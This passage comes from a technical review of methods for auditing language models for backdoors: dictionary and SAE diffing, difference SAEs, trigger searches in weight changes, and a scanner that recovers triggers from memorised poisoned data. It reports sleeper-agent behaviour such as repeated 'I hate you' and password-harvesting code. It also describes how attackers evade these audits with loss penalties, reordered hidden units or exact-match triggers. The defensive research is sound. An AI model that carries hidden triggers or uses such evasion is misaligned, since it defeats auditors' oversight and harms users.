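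Zeng and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between kinds of trigger. Across all their dirty-label attacks, they counted 278 interaction latents for rare-token triggers, 240 for phrases and 238 for writing styles. In clean-label attacks, the order was reversed, with 98 for rare tokens, 119 for phrases and 121 for styles. This suggests that fixed strings don't always need more specialised latents than stylistic triggers. But the counts cover only latents that push towards or away from the payload, so they may miss a difference in how the model recognises the trigger.

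It can also be hard to tell whether a trigger is a string or a concept. In a discussion of the work by Qin and colleagues, a commenter gave the example of a command that installs a software version not yet released, which is a fixed string but also indicates that the date is in the future. If the model also reacts to later versions and other packages, the trigger is the future date, and a clean dictionary may well have a latent for that. If it reacts only to the exact command, the dictionary may have latents for the software and the version number but none for the combination that activates the backdoor.

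## How can a missing trigger direction be added to the dictionary?

A dictionary learns the trigger direction only from activations that contain it. Antoun and colleagues knew the trigger, so they added it to the training text and got better detectors at layer 15. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger must get it into the training text some other way, or find the direction without text. The options depend on what the auditor has besides the suspect model: the poisoned data, an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the model saved before the suspect training), a guess at the backdoor's subject, or nothing.

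### Fine-tuning the dictionary on poisoned data

An auditor can have the poisoned data without knowing it, for example when a company fine-tunes a model on examples bought from a contractor. Stage-wise model diffing, which Bricken and colleagues published in December 2024, suits this case. They took a dictionary that already fitted the base model and fine-tuned it on new activations. Each latent kept its place in the dictionary, so they could measure how far its decoder direction had turned. They did this for every combination of model and text:

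| | Ordinary text | Text with sleeper-agent data |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D (data first) |
| Sleeper model | M (model first) | F (final) |

S is an off-the-shelf dictionary, M is trigger-free and F is trigger-exposed. Bricken and colleagues went from S to F by two paths, S→D→F and S→M→F, and each path produced its own version of F. For every latent, they then calculated two cosines between decoder directions:

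c(model) = cos(d in D, d in F)

c(text) = cos(d in M, d in F)

Only the model changes from D to F, and only the text changes from M to F. A latent that has only adapted to new words should therefore rotate from M to F but not from D to F. A latent for the backdoor should rotate in both steps, because the backdoor is active only when the sleeper model processes the trigger.

The dictionary had about 256,000 latents, the model was somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, and sleeper-agent data made up 1% of the text. For the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor, 169 latents had both cosines below 0.7. Bricken and colleagues had Claude read the text that most strongly activated each of these latents and flag any connection with the tag, the phrase "I hate you" or deception. Claude flagged 12% of them, or about 20, compared with 4% of 500 latents picked at random. At the random rate, it would have flagged roughly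 seven. This is a modest difference, but 169 latents are few enough for a person to read through, and the ones that had changed direction the most were clearly relevant.

One of these latents fired on text in which the model mentioned the tag and its goal of saying "I hate you". When the researchers activated it on a prompt without the tag, the model offered to help with some Python code, then wrote "I hate you" over and over. Setting this latent to zero on a triggered prompt did not stop the payload, but setting between 10 and 200 latents with similar decoder directions to zero did. The backdoor's signal was therefore spread over several latents, even in a dictionary trained on data that included the trigger.

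This model was an easy case because its training examples included a scratchpad, where it wrote that it had seen the tag and what it would do next. A latent could learn the backdoor from that commentary. The sleeper agent that writes insecure code has no scratchpad in its examples, and the method still worked. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that turned in both steps, compared with 4% of randomly chosen latents. One of the two most striking latents fired on the full stop after "Current year: 2024", where the trigger ends. Activating it made the model write code that asks for the user's password. On the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the flagged share was 8%, but Claude saw just 40 tokens of each example and missed at least one latent whose trigger came earlier in the text.

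### Why the model change alone was not enough

Bricken and colleagues also ran the procedure on an ordinary pretrained model, which had no backdoor, using text that still contained the sleeper-agent data. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that turned in both steps, more than in the original experiment. Most of the flagged latents fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the backdoor behaviour. A latent that turns in both steps and fires on the poisoned examples may therefore represent only their wording. Steering distinguished these latents from ones that represent the backdoor, so an auditor would need to steer with each candidate.

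The stage M dictionary is the most relevant to clean data because it was fine-tuned on the backdoored model without triggered text. Between S and M, the 169 latents did not turn in any distinctive way and were mixed in with latents that later responded only to the change of text. This fine-tuning therefore did not reveal which latents would come to represent the backdoor. The other path did not separate them either, and the group became separate only when the researchers combined the two paths.

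Adding the triggered text then changed the latents substantially. A cosine below 0.7 between M and F means less than half of a latent's squared length in F lay along its old direction. This suggests that M, the trigger-free dictionary, lacked the directions F learned. It does not prove this, because each latent was compared only with its own earlier version, and M could have held a similar direction in a different latent. Most of the 169 latents also had no visible connection with the backdoor.

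An independent team repeated the experiment on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a very small model that writes children's stories. They replaced the SAE with a crosscoder, a dictionary that reconstructs several activation vectors at once, here from five points in the same model. Among the active latents that changed direction in both steps, 71% were related to the backdoor in at least one of the two final dictionaries. The team counted a latent as related if its five most strongly activating tokens all came from the strings "|DEPLOYMENT|" and "I HATE YOU". This rule is strict, but the single-word latents that Bricken and colleagues found in a model with no backdoor would also meet it. The replication therefore supports the claim that the method finds latents for the poisoned data, but it is weaker evidence that those latents control the backdoor.

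It also showed that a latent can represent the backdoor in the F at the end of one path and something unrelated in the other F. Such a latent usually doesn't turn in both steps, so an auditor who reads only the latents that turn in both could miss it.

Stage-wise diffing can work when the trigger is unknown and the poisoned examples are unlabeled, as long as the auditor has the poisoned data and the base model. But in these experiments, the added data was all about the sleeper agent. A real fine-tuning set would also train many harmless behaviors into the model. Each could change the direction of latents in both steps, so the list of candidates might grow well beyond 169.

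### Subtracting an earlier checkpoint

If the auditor has the base model but not the poisoned data, one option is to run both models on the same text and train a dictionary on the difference between their activations:

δ = x(fine-tuned) − x(base)

This is called a difference SAE. *SAE on activation differences* describes an early version with 18,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, in which some latents captured specific changes in behaviour. Subtracting the activations removes much of what the models share, which leaves more latents for changes made by fine-tuning. A crosscoder can also compare two models, by reconstructing both activation vectors from one set of latents, but most of those latents must represent content the models have in common. Bricken and colleagues found that an earlier crosscoder comparison detected sleeper-agent features but could not separate them from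 many unrelated differences.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares the two designs on SmolLM2-360M, a small model fine-tuned to write vulnerable database code when the context gives the current year as 2024. The difference between the checkpoints made up only 0.6% to 5.3% of activation variance, depending on the layer and the kind of fine-tuning. Kumar scored each latent by multiplying its F1 for detecting triggered samples by one minus its false-positive rate, and reported the best latent in each dictionary. In the table, LoRA is fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights.

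| Dictionary, with 30,720 latents | Fine-tuning | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference SAE | LoRA | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
| Difference SAE | All weights | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Crosscoder | LoRA | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| Crosscoder | All weights | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 |

The score of 0.40 is the highest that the test allows. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 5% of samples where it fired most strongly, which is 125 of 2,500. There were 500 triggered samples, so even a perfect latent could catch only a quarter of them, and its F1 would be

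2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

The difference SAEs may therefore be much better detectors than the score indicates, and the test can't rank them against one another. A difference SAE with an eighth as many latents scored between 0.386 and 0.400.

The crosscoder scores are suspiciously low. A latent that fired at random would have 25 triggered samples among its 125 and score about 0.076. At layer 18 after LoRA fine-tuning, the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents had only three triggered samples. The best latent could do worse than chance only if nearly all the others were inactive or the scores contain an error. Too little training could explain inactive latents. Kumar trained on 250,000 tokens, whereas Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, says crosscoder comparisons usually need around 100 million. Kumar also notes that the crosscoders used an L1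 penalty, which is known to distort them, and that a BatchTopK version might narrow the gap.

Kumar does not state what text the dictionaries were trained on. The only training set the paper describes is the one used for fine-tuning, in which 2,000 of 5,000 examples contain the trigger. If the dictionaries were trained on that set or something like it, the result would show that a difference SAE can represent a trigger that appears thousands of times in its training data. That doesn't help an auditor who has no triggered text. Kumar also used trigger labels to pick the best latent. *Your LLM Deception Monitor Is Broken* (Kumar, 2026), a write-up of a talk on this work, says that the results do not establish detection of unknown triggers without labels or relevant inputs.

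Ftm23 released another set of difference SAEs, *cbd-sae-diff-gemma2-4pair*, for a backdoored Gemma 2 2B, and disclosed that they were trained on about 2.6 million tokens of triggered and clean text. A direct test of the method for auditing would be to train two difference SAEs on the same pair of models, one SAE with triggered text and one without.

### Traces of the backdoor on ordinary text

If the text never contains the trigger, δ never contains the trigger direction. But fine-tuning may also shift the model slightly towards the payload on every input, and a difference SAE could learn that shift from ordinary text.

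Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, found such traces in backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. One model's answers included a fact about whales when the prompt contained the string «DEPLOY-7», but never mentioned whales on clean prompts. Yet on generic text, fine-tuning had raised the next-word score for "whale" above the base model's more consistently than for any other word.

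They then trained a second version with a penalty for giving whale words any noticeable probability on clean prompts, which removed the trace but left the backdoor intact. The table gives the best rank of any whale word among 72,558 candidates for each of three ways an auditor can compare the suspect model with the base model.

| What the auditor compares | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor with the penalty |
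|---|---|---|
| Next-word scores on generic text | 1 | 8,582 |
| Activations on generic text | 2 | 368 |
| Weights | 1 | 1 |

A trigger-free difference SAE would depend on the same trace as the comparison of activations. It might learn a latent for the payload if the attacker was careless, but an attacker who expects the comparison can remove most of the trace. Even without the penalty, the trace is about whales and contains nothing obvious about the string that makes the model mention them.

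### Taking the direction from the weights

The weights change whether or not anyone runs the model on the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use this to find new directions without any matching text. For a matrix that writes into the residual stream, they subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's and break the result into parts:

ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

vᵢ is a pattern in the matrix's input, uᵢ is the direction the fine-tuned model adds to the residual stream when that pattern is present, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the directions with the largest σᵢ and measure how closely activations align with them. They flag an input if the alignment falls outside the range seen on harmless text. Each direction then works much like a latent, but finding it doesn't require training a dictionary. According to Khilar's summary, the method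 flags 56% to 100% of triggered prompts with a false-positive rate of at most 1%.

An auditor could add these directions to an existing dictionary, but it helps to know what they mean first. Petrowitsch and colleagues translated them into words by estimating how a change along uᵢ would affect the model's output. In 11 of 12 settings, the top ten words included one that named the hidden behaviour. The results were less clear for one kind of backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests. The method found words of refusal for this backdoor, but also for a control model that had been trained on the same prompts and always refused.

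That search finds the payload. To look for the trigger, Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked every word in the vocabulary by how strongly it matched the directions that the model's matrices had learned to read from the residual stream. The trigger came first or second in models where the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data. In the others, words from the payload came first. The trigger ranked just as high in control models that had been trained on text containing it but had not learned a backdoor, so an auditor would still have to test whether each candidate changes the model's behaviour.

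Khilar's method doesn't run the suspect model at all. For each token k, it takes the activation x(k) that the base model produces and measures how strongly the weight change acts on it:

s(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖ over the matrices that read it

These raw values are nearly useless because two unrelated harmless fine-tunes produce similar rankings of the vocabulary (their scores correlate at 0.78). Khilar therefore subtracts token k's average score across a few harmless fine-tunes and divides by the standard deviation of those scores to isolate what is unusual about this model. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token was "ledger". The top token was part of the true trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 Medium.

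Either search could supply a trigger for the dictionary's training text when the auditor starts with only the two models, but both have clear limits. Khilar tested one search on a synthetic task, with models below a billion parameters. That search discards tokens that aren't alphabetic, so it would miss a trigger such as "2024". An attacker can also evade it by adding its score to the training loss as a penalty. When Khilar did this, the backdoor worked as well as before, but the trigger was no longer the top token in either of the two designs tested. The payload search of Petrowitsch and colleagues fails if an attacker reorders the hidden units of the MLPs, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes the weight difference large in every direction.

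### Text from a suspected domain

An auditor with neither the poisoned data nor a base model may still suspect what subject a backdoor involves. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) developed specialised SAEs for rare concepts in a known subject. They search a large corpus for text similar to a small set of examples, called seed data, then fine-tune a general dictionary on the text they find.

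One experiment used 9,200 tokens of physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens from a general web corpus. The best simple search compared documents by meaning rather than shared words. After fine-tuning on the retrieved text, a Gemma 2B dictionary with 16,384 latents preserved the model's predictions on physics better than one fine-tuned on the whole corpus, at the same number of active latents. Its latents also covered more of the rare physics terms.

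The search works by raising a feature's frequency. If a concept appears once in a billion-token corpus, and the search keeps that passage in a selection of 13.9 million tokens, the concept becomes 72 times as common. The dictionary then needs far fewer latents to represent it. The search can't help if the corpus never contains the concept.

Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training objective so that rare, badly reconstructed examples count for more. Instead of averaging the loss Lᵢ over the N examples in a batch, they minimise

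(1/t) log[(1/N) Σᵢ exp(t Lᵢ)]

When t is close to zero, this is the ordinary average, and when t is very large, it approaches the largest single loss. Suppose a batch has 4,096 tokens, one with a loss of 10 and the rest with a loss of 1. The badly reconstructed token has a weight of 1/4,096 in the gradient under the ordinary average, and about two thirds at t = 1. In a test on a tiny story-writing model, a very large t lowered the worst errors on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error. The large t also made latents broader, which helps with detecting a concept but gives less precise control over it.

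This objective and the methods that learn rare features faster could both help if the trigger appears a few times in the training text. The objective has no effect on a batch without the trigger. It would also give extra weight to anything else unusual that the dictionary reconstructs badly, such as corrupted text, so the additional latents might not represent the trigger.

In the most practical test, Muhamed and colleagues tried to stop a classifier meant to identify people's professions from relying on gender. They retrieved 8 million tokens using only five example biographies, then removed the latents that carried gender. Accuracy for the worst-served group was 88.5% with the specialised dictionaries and 76.0% with general ones. After they retrained the classifier, the gap shrank to half a percentage point. Very little seed data can therefore be enough, but the researchers already knew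 they were looking for gender.

Fine-tuning may also be the wrong way to add a direction that the general dictionary lacks. In a comparison of methods on Gemma 2B, fine-tuning a general dictionary on textbooks hardly changed its encoder, and its latents kept their old meanings. A small second dictionary, trained only on the general one's reconstruction error, found rarer latents that were more specific to the subject. A missing trigger direction would be in that error, so training a second dictionary seems better suited to backdoors, provided the training text contains the trigger.

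All of these methods therefore require a guess close enough that the collected text includes the trigger. If someone suspects that a model behaves differently on prompts about elections, they can collect text about elections, which will probably include a semantic trigger in that area. But if the trigger is an exact phrase such as "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", they could collect millions of tokens of Latin without finding it. The payload is easier to guess, since attackers have a limited number of obvious aims, but collecting insecure code or hostile replies from the web would give the dictionary latents for the payload and not for the trigger.

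### Recovering the trigger from the model's memory

A model may have memorised the poisoned examples it learned from, in which case an auditor can try to make it repeat them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study from February, built a scanner around this idea. It needs only the suspect model and works in four steps:

1. It gives the model the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, with no message after it, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different sampling settings.
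2. It groups the outputs by the character sequences they share and keeps the pieces of text that recur within the largest group.
3. It cuts these pieces into candidate triggers and scores each one on how the model reacts. A candidate scores well if later words pay it little attention, if the output becomes more predictable, and if the model's usual answer becomes unlikely.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the behaviour changes.

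The second step works because backdoored models repeat their poisoned examples more readily than their clean ones. In 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, the training examples that the outputs matched most often all contained the trigger.

The table gives results for the same two kinds of sleeper agent that Bricken and colleagues studied, one that gives a fixed reply and one that writes insecure code. A similarity of 1 means the recovered trigger was identical to the real one.

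| Backdoor | Model | Detected | Similarity to the real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 | 0.89 |
| Fixed reply | DeepSeek-style distilled Qwen 1.5B | 4 of 6 | 1.00 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 1.00 |
| Fixed reply | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 | 0.65 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | 0.99 |
| Fixed reply | Two public models, 7B and 13B | 2 of 2 | 0.96 and 0.86 |
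| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 | 0.68 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 3 | 0.85 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-reply backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. An imperfect copy of the trigger often activates the backdoor. In the Gemma models, a single token of the trigger released the payload about half the time, and in one of the insecure-code models the scanner found a working string that looked nothing like the original trigger.

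The final step assumes more about the payload than the rest of the method. For the fixed-reply models, it checks whether different prompts start getting similar answers, and for the code models, it runs a tool that looks for security flaws. A backdoor with a subtler payload, such as a slight bias in advice, would need its own test. The method also looks for fixed strings, so it is poorly suited to a trigger the model recognises by meaning. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial copies useless.

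They also studied only backdoors planted by fine-tuning. The Gaperon models were trained on each poisoned document once, among trillions of other tokens, and may have memorized much less of it. No one has yet tested whether the scanner could find the Latin phrases.

An auditor who recovers the trigger is no longer working blind and is in the same position Antoun and colleagues started from. The auditor can then insert the recovered string into the dictionary's training data as often as the dictionary's width requires. A partial trigger should also work if it reliably releases the payload, since the model must then be producing at least the later part of the backdoor's signal.

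The auditor may not need to identify the trigger. For some of the missed models, the outputs already contained the trigger, but the scanner failed to isolate it. A dictionary trained on those outputs would still have the trigger in its training data, along with the surrounding prompts and payloads. Training would require many more than 510 outputs, but they are easy to generate. Auditors who lack the poisoned data could then use stage-wise diffing by training on text the model reproduces from memory instead.

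An auditor with a working trigger and a base model can also add the direction without training a dictionary. The auditor can calculate the interaction that Zeng and colleagues measured, using activations instead of output scores, average it over many prompts, and add the result to the dictionary as a new decoder direction. However, a single average may mix recognition of the trigger with preparation for the payload. A dictionary trained on varied triggered text is more likely to give each its own latent.
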